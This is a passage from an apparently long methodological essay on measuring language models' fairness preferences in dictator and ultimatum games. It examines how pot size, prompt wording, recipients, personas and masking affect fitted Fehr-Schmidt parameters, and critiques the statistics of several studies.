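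It also requires strange expectations about the responder. In one response, Mistral advised keeping $1 and offering $9 to make acceptance more likely. Even if the responder were certain to accept $9, a selfish proposer would earn more on average from this offer than from an even split only if the responder refused even splits more than 80 percent of the time. A proposer with α above 1/8 would rather have the $9 offer refused than accepted. If Mistral's proposals do come from fear of refusal, they reflect a mistaken prediction about the responder, and a negative α fitted to them would misrepresent that mistake as a preference for having less than the other player.

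## Changing the size of the pot

Cook and colleagues describe their models' preferences as consistent because the share of the pot each model offered did not depend on the pot's size. Researchers can check this by changing only one number in the prompt, and the Fehr-Schmidt model makes a definite prediction about the result.

### What the formula predicts

With a pot of P dollars, the utility of offering the share p, measured in dollars, is

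U = P × [(1 − p) − β · max(1 − 2p, 0) − α · max(2p − 1, 0)]

For any given share, Fehr-Schmidt utility is proportional to the pot, so changing the pot cannot change which share is best. A dictator with β = 0.6 gives $5 out of $10 and $5,000 out of $10,000. If a model's preferred share changes with the pot, no fixed values of α and β can explain its offers.

A language model that always answers one half, or always answers zero, also passes this test. Passing is therefore only weak evidence for the Fehr-Schmidt model, though failing would be evidence against it.

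Changing the size of the pot is more useful for separating the standard formula from its rivals. In Fehr and Schmidt's variant with a squared penalty, a dictator whose penalty is 0.05 times the square of the lead in dollars gives until the lead has shrunk to $5, which means giving $2.50 out of $10 but $47.50 out of $100. A norm follower could instead give a smaller share of a larger pot. If the discomfort of breaking the norm (γ) stays the same while the pot (P) grows, the best share to offer is 1/2 − P/(2γ), which falls as P rises. With only one pot size, the two dictators can behave identically.

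| Dictator | $10 pot | $50 pot | $100 pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula, β = 0.6 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Squared penalty of 0.05 | 25% | 45% | 47.5% |
| Norm follower, γ = 100 | 45% | 25% | 0% |
| Focal answer of one half | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The prediction depends on how noise changes with the size of the pot. Cook and colleagues measure payoffs as shares of the pot, so their formula assumes that noise grows in proportion to the pot and that offers, as shares, are equally spread out at every pot size. If the noise were a fixed number of dollars, it would matter less in larger pots, and these shares would be less spread out. Phi 4's fitted λ of 0.31 amounts to $3.10 in a $10 pot. The table keeps the noise at $3.10 and changes only the pot.

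| Pot | Chance of offering half | Average offer |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 12% | 0.46 |
| $10 | 42% | 0.43 |
| $100 | 99.8% | 0.50 |

The average offer shifts by only seven percentage points, while the chance of an even split rises from about one in eight to almost certain. A researcher who compared only average offers would miss most of the change.

However, varying the pot size does not determine the parameters, because the price of giving stays the same. A smaller λ, with β and α adjusted to match, predicts the same offers at every pot size.

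### Higher stakes for people

*Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen et al., 2011) reports the best-known experiment on high stakes, which took place in villages in Northeast India. Because local wages were low, the researchers could offer pots from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or roughly 1.6 to 1,600 hours' pay. The average offer fell from 24 percent of the smallest pot to 12 percent of the largest, and responders became less likely to reject low offers as the pot grew.

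Both changes conflict with the standard Fehr-Schmidt formula, in which a responder's minimum acceptable share does not depend on the size of the pot. If responders tolerate smaller shares of large pots, a selfish proposer should also offer a smaller share, so the lower offers do not show that proposers cared less about fairness when more money was involved. A dictator game could have ruled out this selfish explanation, but Andersen and colleagues did not run one.

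Only 24 of the 458 proposers divided 20,000 rupees, so the evidence at the top of the range is also limited. In a 2019 meta-analysis of stakes in both games, Larney, Rotella and Barclay warned that the sample was too small to show whether the pattern is typical of people. To obtain low offers, Andersen and colleagues also explained in the instructions why a proposer might offer as little as possible.

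### Ten models and five pots

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, gave ten language models the same ultimatum instructions and a version adapted for a dictator game. They used the four original pots and added one of 200,000 rupees. Half the prompts gave the model no starting wealth, and half gave it 493 rupees, the average that some of the Indian participants had earned beforehand. They sent each prompt 150 times, for a total of 300 responses for each game and pot.

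These are the average shares that the models gave as dictators, with both levels of wealth combined.

| Model | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 20.7% | 19.6% | 12.7% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4 | 49.0% | 48.3% | 49.7% | 47.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 48.2% | 46.1% | 42.7% | 46.8% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.7% | 38.5% | 12.7% | 26.7% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.5% | 14.4% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
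| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.4% | 22.7% | 24.8% | 13.1% | 16.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 25.4% | 47.0% | 30.9% | 44.8% | 24.8% |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.5% | 10.1% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% | 50.0% |

(Two of the names may be wrong. The identifiers that Polachek and colleagues list for GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 appear to belong to GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.)

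GPT-4 gave a nearly constant share of about half the pot, and DeepSeek-R1 gave a nearly constant share of about zero. GPT-4o's share was fairly close to constant, but the shares of the other seven models changed with the size of the pot. GPT-5.1 gave almost half of the smallest and largest pots but only an eighth of the middle one. The Fehr-Schmidt formula can't produce this pattern with either kind of noise, because an average share below a quarter of the pot requires β to be less than 1/2, and when β is less than 1/2, a larger pot can only leave the average share unchanged or move it toward zero.

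The changes do not look much like a response to stakes, either. Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half of 200 rupees and exactly a fifth of 2,000 rupees in all 300 responses at each amount. At 20,000 rupees, its average and standard error match an equal mixture of those two answers, so it may have given half at one level of wealth and a fifth at the other. When a model's answer to a given prompt barely varies, hundreds of repetitions add little information. The drop from half to a fifth could come from the particular number in the prompt and might disappear at 1,900 or 2,100 rupees.

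Only the Indian participants played for real money, so "stakes" also means something different for the models. Every prompt included an instruction to respond as if human, so a model's answer may be a prediction about people. The dictator instructions, like the ultimatum ones, included the advice that the smallest possible offer would earn the most. A model that gave nothing may have just followed that advice.

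### The same pots in the ultimatum game

The results from the ultimatum game allow a direct comparison with Andersen and colleagues' participants.

| Proposer | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.2% | 17.4% | 14.4% | 12.1% | not run |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.5% | 38.9% | 38.7% | 28.1% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4 | 16.7% | 18.2% | 32.1% | 25.3% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4o | 35.4% | 35.5% | 37.3% | 28.1% | 37.4% |
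| GPT-5.1 | 49.7% | 44.3% | 42.6% | 41.8% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.9% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.8% | 34.6% | 36.6% | 36.9% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.3% | 2.8% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 5.0% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Opus 4.1 | 22.8% | 37.0% | 7.8% | 13.5% | 12.9% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 38.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 35.0% |

Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5) offered more than people did at every pot size with human data. Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 always offered less. The other four offered more than people at some sizes and less at others. GPT-4, for example, went from below the human average to twice that average as the pot grew, partly because people offered less at larger sizes.

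Because the responder can refuse in the ultimatum game, offers should be at least as high as in the dictator game. Five of the ten models fit this prediction: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Opus 4.1 and, except at 200,000 rupees, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other five mostly gave more as dictators, which Polachek and colleagues interpret as a failure to distinguish the two games. (One column heading in the paper's summary table reverses this comparison.)

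GPT-4 is the clearest case of a model whose choices in the two games don't fit a single guilt parameter (β). It gave about half as a dictator, which implies a β above 1/2. A proposer with that β should also offer half in the ultimatum game, but GPT-4 offered between 17 and 32 percent. The instructions may partly explain the difference, because the ultimatum version contains a much longer argument for a minimal offer.

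Only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a smaller share each time the pot grew. Polachek and colleagues suggest that it could take the value of the stakes into account. But a simpler rule, always offering one rupee, would produce much the same pattern, because one rupee is 5 percent of 20 rupees, 0.5 percent of 200 and 0.05 percent of 2,000. Kimi K1.5 evidently offered exactly one rupee every time the pot was 20 rupees. Gemini's average offers at the larger pots were somewhat above one rupee, so this rule can explain only part of the decline in the share it offered.

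The effect of starting wealth is hard to explain with inequality aversion. A proposer who counted the 493 rupees as part of their lead should offer at least as much as one without the money. But nine of the ten models offered less when they had it, by 1 to 15 percentage points in the regressions. Wealth made no significant difference among Andersen and colleagues' participants.

Polachek and colleagues also regress the share offered on the logarithm of the pot, which treats each tenfold increase as an equal step. For people, the share falls by about 4.6 percentage points per step. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimated slope is zero to three decimal places, although its average offer rose from 8.5 to 38.9 percent and then fell back to 10.1 percent as the pot grew. A slope near zero therefore doesn't show that the pot has no effect, because a straight line can't capture a rise followed by a fall.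 The same problem occurs with GPT-5.1's dictator gifts, where a line through the five averages falls by only one percentage point per step.

### The coefficients behind the claim of invariance

Cook and colleagues varied the pot at random from prompt to prompt and included it in their regressions of the offer. They report the coefficient on the pot as 0.000 or −0.000 for every model in the dictator game.

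These coefficients give the change in the offer for each additional dollar, so three decimal places are far too few. A coefficient of 0.0004 would appear as 0.000, but adding $500 to the pot would raise the offer by 0.2 of the pot. Cook and colleagues do not state the range of pots they used, but the dictator prompts they print have pots of $510 and $1,000,000. Over that range, even a coefficient of 0.0000004 would move the offer by 0.4 of the pot. The standard errors also round to 0.000, so readers can't calculate how large the effect might be.

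The coefficients for OLMo 2 and Llama 4 Scout carry a star, which presumably marks statistical significance. (Gemma 3's does too, but its offers never varied, so the star is meaningless.) The regressions therefore detected some effect of the pot on two models, but they don't show how large it is. For OLMo 2 it is probably modest, because the pot, the wording and the request for a rationale together explain only about 15 percent of the variation in its offers. For Scout they explain about 90 percent. Most of this must come from the wording, which moved Scout's offers from near zero to near one half, but the pot's contribution is unknown.

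Cook and colleagues' regressions for the currency-trade version of the game are easier to interpret. They use the logarithm of the pot and cover five models, with 39 responses from each. The table converts the coefficients into the change in the offer when the pot becomes ten times as large. The conversion assumes natural logarithms because Cook and colleagues don't state the base. With base 10, the figures would be less than half as large.

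| Model | Change per tenfold increase | Range within two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | −2.1 points | −4.8 to +0.7 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | +4.4 points | −3.9 to +12.7 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | +9.4 points | −2.5 to +21.4 |
| Phi 4 | −5.8 points | −17.7 to +6.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 0 | offers never varied |

None of these effects is statistically significant, but thirty-nine responses are too few to show that the size of the pot has no effect. The ranges are wide, and Phi 4's includes a decline almost four times as steep as the one Andersen and colleagues found in people. Only OLMo 2's estimate is reasonably precise, and its range barely includes the human figure.

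The currency trade is also a poor test of whether pot size matters, because it pushed many offers toward zero, where they had little room to fall. Cook and colleagues nevertheless cite these regressions in support of invariance, along with the Llama 4 ones that include Scout's starred coefficient. The published coefficients do not establish even their more cautious conclusion that most models are "largely insensitive to pot size", though it may well be true of those that nearly always offered half.

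### Crossing pots with wordings

The effect of pot size can depend on the prompt's wording. Polachek and colleagues ran a second version of the ultimatum prompt, which repeated near the end that the model should respond as if it were human. With the original prompt, Opus 4.1's offers fell by about 4.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the pot, close to the human figure, but with the second version they fell by only 0.5 points. Sonnet 4.5's offers varied between 30 and 40 percent with the original prompt and were exactly 30 percent of every pot with the second.

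The remedy is to combine every pot with every wording. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) designed a dictator game this way, using every whole-dollar pot from $5 to $15 and several equivalent versions of the instructions. They listed the whole-dollar gifts the model could choose. They tested small and medium-sized open-weight models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, and turned off random sampling so that differences between answers had to come from the prompts or their interventions.

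However, Tak and colleagues were studying emotion. They induced sadness either by telling the model to act sad or by adding a steering vector to its internal states. Both methods increased giving in the models that reasoned before answering, but their effects on the other models were weaker and less consistent. The design could show whether a model gives the same share of $5 as of $15, and whether this depends on the wording, but the paper reports these effects only for all pots and wordings together.

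Even with a full breakdown, we would learn little about high stakes, because the largest pot is only three times the smallest. If offers fell at the rate Andersen and colleagues found, the share offered would be about two percentage points lower for the largest pot than for the smallest. Rounding would have a larger effect. A model that always gave half, rounded down to a whole dollar, would give 40 percent of $5 and 47 percent of $15, so it could seem more generous with the larger pot.

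### What a good test would report

A good test would space the pots evenly on a logarithmic scale, say from $10 to $1,000,000, and report the distribution of offers at each size. The averages would show any dip like GPT-5.1's, and the spread of offers would show whether the noise is closer to a fixed number of dollars or a fixed share of the pot. Including nearby pots, such as $990 and $1,010 alongside $1,000, would show how much of the variation comes from the particular number.

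The researcher should also decide in advance how large a change would matter, because statistical significance depends on the number of responses as well as the size of the difference. GPT-4's average gifts of 49.7 and 47.6 percent at neighbouring pots differ significantly, but hardly anyone would call that a change in its preferences. In an equivalence test, the researcher sets a margin, for example five percentage points, and claims invariance only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it, as GPT-4's would. If a model's offers varied as much as Phi 4's fitted parameters imply, comparing two pots with this margin would take about 200 responses to each. Cook and colleagues had 120 per model across all pots and three wordings. The responses should also come from many wordings, since repeating one prompt measures only how the model answers that prompt.

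Finally, some pots should be odd numbers of dollars, with only whole-dollar gifts allowed, so that a language model can't split them evenly. The Fehr-Schmidt model predicts which way it should round. With $5 to divide, giving $2 leaves the dictator a dollar ahead, with a utility of 3 − β, while giving $3 leaves them a dollar behind, with a utility of 2 − α. The dictator should prefer giving $2 to giving $3 unless β is greater than 1 + α.

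This tests the published estimates. For seven of the eight models that mostly offered about half, the estimates imply that gifts of $2 should be more common than gifts of $3. OLMo 2's β of 3.68 and α of 1.10, like all the other parameter values that fit its offers equally well, imply that it should give $3 more often than $2. If OLMo 2 usually kept the extra dollar, its fitted parameters would have failed to predict even a slightly different division of money.

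## Changing the wording and the recipient

Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 44% of the pot when Cook and colleagues told it that it was Player A, but recommended offering about 1% when they asked it to advise Player A. Whether this is evidence against a stable preference depends on what the new prompt changed.

A paraphrase changes a prompt's wording but keeps the payoffs, the recipient, the person deciding and the goal the same, so a model with stable preferences should make the same offers. A prompt that names a different recipient, assigns another role or states a new goal poses a different decision, so a different offer would not be inconsistent. For example, someone with stable preferences may give a friend half of $10 and a stranger nothing. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, this person would need a guilt parameter (β) above 1/2 for the friend and another below 1/2 for the stranger, because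 the formula doesn't include who the other player is.

The number of words that change is a poor guide to how much the task changes. The prompts that Zhang and colleagues wrote for a "generous" and a "selfish" decision maker differ in one word, but that word is an instruction about how to decide. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by contrast, retells a whole game in which players choose how many tokens to contribute to a shared fund. The retelling keeps the rules but describes community members investing in a project. Llama 3.3 70B (2024) contributed 93.5 percent of its tokens in the original and 94.0 percent in the retelling. For OpenAI's o1-mini (2024), the share of free riders, who benefit from the fund without contributing their part, fell from 69.3 to 45.7 percent. The paper concludes that the story did not significantly alter the models' core behavior, which describes Llama better than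 o1-mini. The word "community" may also suggest a norm of contributing, so the retelling may be more than a paraphrase.

### Ten wordings of one request

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) wrote ten neutral paraphrases of their dictator game request by hand. One began "Assume, you have" and an amount with its unit, followed by an instruction to decide how to distribute that amount between the model and a participant. They sent each paraphrase ten times at a temperature of 1, for up to 100 responses per setting.

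They then varied one other thing at a time, using eight system prompts, eight amounts and eight units. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user's message. By default, the system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." and the pot was $10.

The eight models, released between 2023 and 2025, were DeepSeek V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Each answered freely and then, in a separate step, converted its answer into the amounts kept and given. A model that swapped the two amounts in the second step would make a selfish answer look generous.

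Most models usually split the money evenly, whatever the system prompt, amount or unit. When they didn't, they gave away more than half more often than less than half. Grok, Gemini and Llama frequently gave away most of the money. The Fehr-Schmidt model can explain this only as noise, unless α is negative. Qwen kept the larger share more often than the others did. Einwiller and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including training, a lack of self-interest, and reliance on fairness as a safe answer.

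Claude and DeepSeek offered close to half in every setting, while offers from Gemini, Grok and, to some extent, Mixtral were erratic. Gemini's answers changed sharply with small changes in the request. Replacing "Bitcoin" with "BTC", another name for the same currency, also made its offers far more generous.

Other changes in the experiment altered the decision itself. Some prompts replaced dollars with liters of water or kilograms of rice, which a dictator might reasonably share differently. Changes to the system prompt were of both kinds. Replacing "You are a helpful assistant." with "You are an assistant." is close to a paraphrase, and short prompts of this kind had little effect except on Mixtral. Four longer prompts, from DeepSeek, Anthropic, xAI and Google products, gave the models much fuller instructions. DeepSeek's prompt made DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama markedly more generous,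 and xAI's did the same for Gemini, GPT and Llama. Anthropic's had no significant effect.

The paper describes these results somewhat inconsistently. It lists Llama both among the models that the longer prompts affected and among those whose splits hardly changed. It also says both that DeepSeek became more generous and that it barely moved from half. A table of averages would settle this, but Einwiller and colleagues only plot the quantiles of the offers. Each plot also combines all ten wordings, so readers can't tell how much of the spread comes from the wording and how much from repeated sampling.

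Einwiller and colleagues also counted two kinds of expressions in the free answers. Epistemic markers, such as "I think" and "definitely", show how committed a speaker is to a claim. They used discourse markers, such as "because" and "therefore", along with if-clauses, as a rough measure of how much a model justified its choice. Under every system prompt, DeepSeek used more discourse markers, and a wider variety of them, when it proposed an even split than when it favored one side. GPT and most of the other models offered little justification.

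Einwiller and colleagues take DeepSeek's pattern as a sign of deeper reasoning. But the counts measure the amount of argument a model produces for its answer, and a model can produce many reasons for an answer it would have given anyway.

### The user, Player B and the adviser

The three versions of the dictator game in the Federal Reserve study differ in more than wording. The first-person version makes the user the recipient, and the adviser version adds the goal of winning as many points as possible.

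The table gives the average offers that Cook and colleagues' regressions imply for each version when the prompt doesn't ask for a rationale.

| Model | Offer to the user | Offer as Player A | Advice to Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Phi 4 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
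| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Given the stated goal, the right advice is to offer nothing, however much the adviser cares about equality. The drops from 0.44 to 0.01 for Mistral Small 3.1 and from 0.45 to 0.01 for Llama 4 Scout are therefore not evidence that either model has unstable preferences.

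The advice is more useful as a test of whether a model understands the game. When the player wanted as many points as possible, Scout and the two Mistral Small models recommended offering almost nothing, so they could evidently find the most profitable offer, or at least recognize what the goal called for. This makes it less likely that their much larger offers as Player A came from a mistaken fear of refusal. OLMo 2, Phi 4 and Mistral v0.3 recommended offering about half for the same goal. They either ignored the goal or misread the rules, and in either case their own offers as Player A are harder to interpret.

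The user and Player B prompts differ in more than the recipient. The first-person prompt replaces the unknown recipient with the user, but it also uses the words "us" and "me" and gives the payoffs in dollars, while the printed template for the Player A version includes no currency. To find out whether the recipient alone matters, a researcher would have to change only who gets the money.

### Rent, yen and currency positions

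Cook and colleagues also disguised the game as other situations, a technique they call prompt masking. In one version, the user has brought home Japanese yen and could exchange them for, say, $100. An acquaintance wants to buy them, and the user asks the model what discount to offer. At a 10% discount, the acquaintance pays $90 and gains $10 at the user's expense. If the acquaintance refuses, the user exchanges the yen for the full $100. The money at stake for each person is the same as in a dictator game with a $100 pot.

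In other versions, a landlord can reduce a tenant's rent, or a currency trader can sell a position to an institutional buyer at a discount. In one of the rent prompts, the user is the tenant and asks how large a reduction the landlord will probably offer, so the model's answer is a forecast rather than a choice.

Cook and colleagues report that masking generally moved offers toward zero. The table shows the five models for which they published regressions, again without a request for a rationale. (Their labels for the two rent versions are ambiguous, and the columns follow the likeliest reading.)

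| Model | Offer as Player A | Landlord's rent reduction | Tenant's forecast | Discount on the yen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Phi 4 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The effect varies widely. Phi 4 advised the user to sell the yen for about half their value, a slightly larger share than it offered as Player A. Gemma 3 became more generous when the game was about rent, perhaps because landlords who are deciding how much to reduce the rent sometimes take off a tenth but rarely take off nothing.

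Phi 4's regression for the currency trade has a constant of 0.42, but this is the predicted discount on a $1 position. For the $201,000 position in the printed prompt, it predicts a discount of about 0.12 if it uses the natural logarithm of the position's value, and 0.29 if it uses base 10. Both Llama 4 models offered nothing in the currency trade and the yen exchange.

Cook and colleagues write that masking leaves the mathematical structure intact. This is true of the money that changes hands, but the Fehr-Schmidt formula also needs a starting point for measuring who is ahead. In the dictator game, nobody owns the pot beforehand, so a dictator who keeps $100 is $100 ahead. The user in the yen example already owns the yen. A sale at full price leaves both people as well off as they were before, so a seller who compares gains from the trade sees no inequality and would offer no discount even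 with a β of 0.9.

The masks also change the recipient. Cook and colleagues chose situations that imply greater social distance between the players, because earlier experiments had found that people give less to more distant recipients. Lower offers under a mask therefore don't confirm Cook and colleagues' suggestion that a preference for equality is fragile. Weaker recall of published experiments may also contribute to the lower offers. And since Cook and colleagues describe the masks as "the product of substantial trial and error", the published ones may have larger effects than a typical rewording would.

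A second yen prompt replaces the acquaintance with the user's best friend and changes almost nothing else. The discount changed by about two percentage points or less in all five models, and none of the differences was statistically significant. OLMo 2's discount changed much more when the yen prompt also asked for a rationale, falling by 21 points, from 0.39 to 0.17, even though the recipient and payoffs stayed the same.

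### Personas

A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person. It changes the decision maker, so a stable model that follows it may well give different answers for different personas.

Cook and colleagues took 60 personas from Nemotron-Personas, a collection of fictional Americans that NVIDIA generated to match census statistics. One is Kayla, a 54-year-old secretary from Dallas, Georgia. They put the descriptions in either the system prompt or the user's message, introduced them in several ways, and collected about 25,000 responses from each model.

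The personas mattered mainly for Gemma 3. A regression on the persona and its place in the prompt explained 65 percent of the variation in Gemma 3's offers according to the table (69 percent according to the text), and 1 to 6 percent for the other six models in the table. Gemma 3 never offered the user anything without a persona, but it often did with one.

For the same personas, Gemma 3's average offer also differed by 18.5 percentage points depending on whether the persona description was in the system prompt or the user's message. The game and the person were the same, so this counts as instability, although developers train models to treat the two kinds of message differently. In separate regressions, a science or engineering degree was associated with slightly lower offers when the description was in the system prompt and slightly higher offers when it was in the user's message.

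Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, combined personas with changes to the game. The ten main models, GPT-4o and open models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3 families, were all released in 2024 and played 10,000 games each. A program randomly drew each persona's age, sex, income, occupation and other traits, along with one of 16 personality types, a temperature between 0 and 1, and a stake between $10 and $100. The recipient was a friend, a stranger the dictator would meet afterward, or a stranger the dictator would never meet. In half of the designs, the dictator could also take money.

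Ma kept only the games in which the model calculated both payoffs correctly, which was 96 percent of games for Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o but 5 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B. Discarding so many games can distort the results. For example, giving nothing requires the least arithmetic, so a weak model's selfish answers may be more likely to pass this filter.

Most models mainly gave nothing or half. Eight of the ten gave significantly more to a stranger they would meet than to one they would not, six gave more to a friend, and seven gave less when they could also take from the recipient. These changes alter the decision itself, and the models usually responded to them as people do. The effect of a larger stake was less consistent. Five models changed the share they gave in the direction found in human studies, and three changed it in the opposite direction.

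The effects of personas varied between models, even within one family. Llama 3.1 405B matched the direction of human results on ten factors and GPT-4o on only two. Ma gives these scores out of 14, but human studies agree on the direction of only 12 of the factors. None of the persona's demographic traits or personality dimensions had a significant effect on GPT-4o. Ma counts this against the model, because the aim was to reproduce human behavior. The same result would help a researcher who wants to estimate a single guilt parameter for GPT-4o.

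In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of adding a persona and changing the answer format. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, collecting 100 valid responses per condition in the dictator game, both roles of the ultimatum game, a public-goods game and a game about risk. They tried 14 personas, defined by sex, age, education, ethnicity or occupation. Separately, they replaced the free choice of a number with a list of 21 options, which in the dictator game ran from $0 to $100 in steps of $5.

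| Change to the prompt | Comparisons | Share with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Any persona | 280 | 35.7% |
| Occupational persona | 120 | 48.3% |
| Other persona | 160 | 26.3% |
| List of options | 20 | 55.0% |

These figures cover all five tasks, so the share for the dictator game alone could be higher or lower. The result for the list is more troubling because the list changed the average choice in 11 of the 20 comparisons, even though it leaves the recipient, the role and the payoffs unchanged and still includes the obvious answers of $0 and $50.

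The number of significant effects is a poor guide to their size. GPT-4o gave exactly $50 in all 100 ordinary dictator games. If 10 of 100 responses under a persona had been $45 instead, the average would have fallen by only 50 cents, but the difference would still have been statistically significant.

Wang and colleagues recommend leaving out personas unless the research question requires them, letting the model state its own number, and reporting how many responses were invalid. They advise against personas partly because much of the text about a social group comes from outsiders, so a model may reproduce how others describe the group. They also note that adding any persona can change a model's answers, and cite research in which labeling a model as male and labeling it as female moved its answers in the same direction.

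### What a prompt leaves unsaid

Changing a single number in a prompt can change more than a researcher intends. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) gave GPT-4o mini the current price of a grocery product and asked it to fill in details that the prompt had left blank. When they raised the price, the model also filled in higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product. In a real experiment that randomized the current price, neither would change.

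These assumptions appear to have distorted the model's choices. Gui and Toubia asked about 1,000 Americans and customers simulated by GPT-4o mini whether they would buy 40 products at prices from zero to twice the usual amount. The Americans bought less as prices rose, but the simulated customers bought most at intermediate prices, perhaps because a low price suggested that the product was cheap everywhere.

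A dictator prompt omits even more details, usually including how rich the recipient is, where the money came from and whether anyone will learn of the decision. A pot of $1,000,000 may suggest a game show or a wealthy company, while a pot of $10 may suggest a classroom experiment. If a model gives away different shares of the two pots, its preferences may be the same in both cases and only its assumptions about the situation may differ. The same applies to the masks, since an institutional buyer is presumably richer than a tenant.

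Gui and Toubia found that specifying the missing details, an obvious remedy, can create a new problem. When they stated the price of a competing product, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor. The model gave the competitor's price far more weight than real shoppers do. In another test, the predictions improved as they added facts about each customer, then got worse as they added more.

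They propose telling the model about the experiment instead. Their revised prompt explains that the price is random, gives its range, and says that each customer sees only one price. With this prompt, GPT-4o mini's average error in predicting the probability of a purchase fell from 0.532 to 0.397. But the prompt also changes the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts what customers will do. That suits a study of human behavior, where the predictions can be checked against real people's answers, but it would not suit a study of the model's own choices, because the model would be predicting other people's choices instead of making its own.

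The diagnosis is still useful for dictator games. For each version of the prompt, a researcher could ask the model in a separate conversation how wealthy the recipient is and how the dictator got the money. If the answers differ between two supposed paraphrases, the prompts may pose different decisions.

### Separating wording from sampling

To find out how much the wording matters, a researcher needs several paraphrases of one decision and several responses to each. The variation in the offers then has two parts:

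total variance = variance between the wordings' averages + average variance within a wording

Suppose two models each answer ten wordings of the game, ten times per wording. One gives nothing or half with equal probability, whatever the wording. The other always gives nothing for five of the wordings and half for the other five. The two models' offers would look about the same when pooled across wordings.

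| | Random answers | Answers that depend on the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance between wordings | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Variance within a wording | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.025 | about 0.08 |

The standard errors differ because one model's answers depend on the wording, so its hundred responses are effectively only ten independent answers. A bootstrap that resamples individual responses ignores this dependence and would give a standard error of about 0.025 for both models. To include the uncertainty from the wording, the researcher has to resample wordings, keeping all the responses to each one together.

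The averages for different wordings would differ a little even for the random model, because ten responses are a small sample. The expected variance from sampling is the variance within a wording divided by the number of responses per wording, or 0.00625 here. A researcher should subtract this from the variance between the averages before attributing any of it to the wording.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports the two kinds of variation separately for survey questions. It measures the standard deviation across 10 random repetitions of one prompt, and across 30 versions of the prompt with the temperature set to zero. When a model gives fewer than two valid answers, the paper treats the variation as undefined, so that refusals aren't counted as perfect stability. Setting the temperature to zero has a drawback for dictator games, because it yields roughly the model's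 most likely answer. A wording that changed the chance of an even split from 90 to 60 percent might leave that answer unchanged.

The effect of wording on offers has to be measured directly, because results from other tasks are no substitute. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the prompt accounted for 36 percent of the variance in how original the models' ideas were but only 4 percent of the variance in how many they produced. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared 42 models' answers to open-ended questions. The average similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same prompt and 0.781 between answers to paraphrases. But similar text is only weak evidence of similar offers, since two nearly identical paragraphs about fairness can end with different offers.

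The researcher should also fit the Fehr-Schmidt parameters to each wording separately before pooling the responses. For the model whose answers depend on the wording, five of these fits would put β below 1/2 and five would put it above. A fit to the pooled offers would put β at exactly 1/2, which doesn't describe the model's response to any of the ten prompts.

Dictator offers determine only the lower and upper rates, so the researcher should compare those rates across wordings. If they differ by less than a margin set in advance, the researcher can pool the paraphrases. Offers to the user, to Player B and to a friend should stay separate even if their rates agree. The fit should exclude answers the model gives as an adviser, because the prompt already specifies what to maximize.

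## Changing the payoffs and the price of giving

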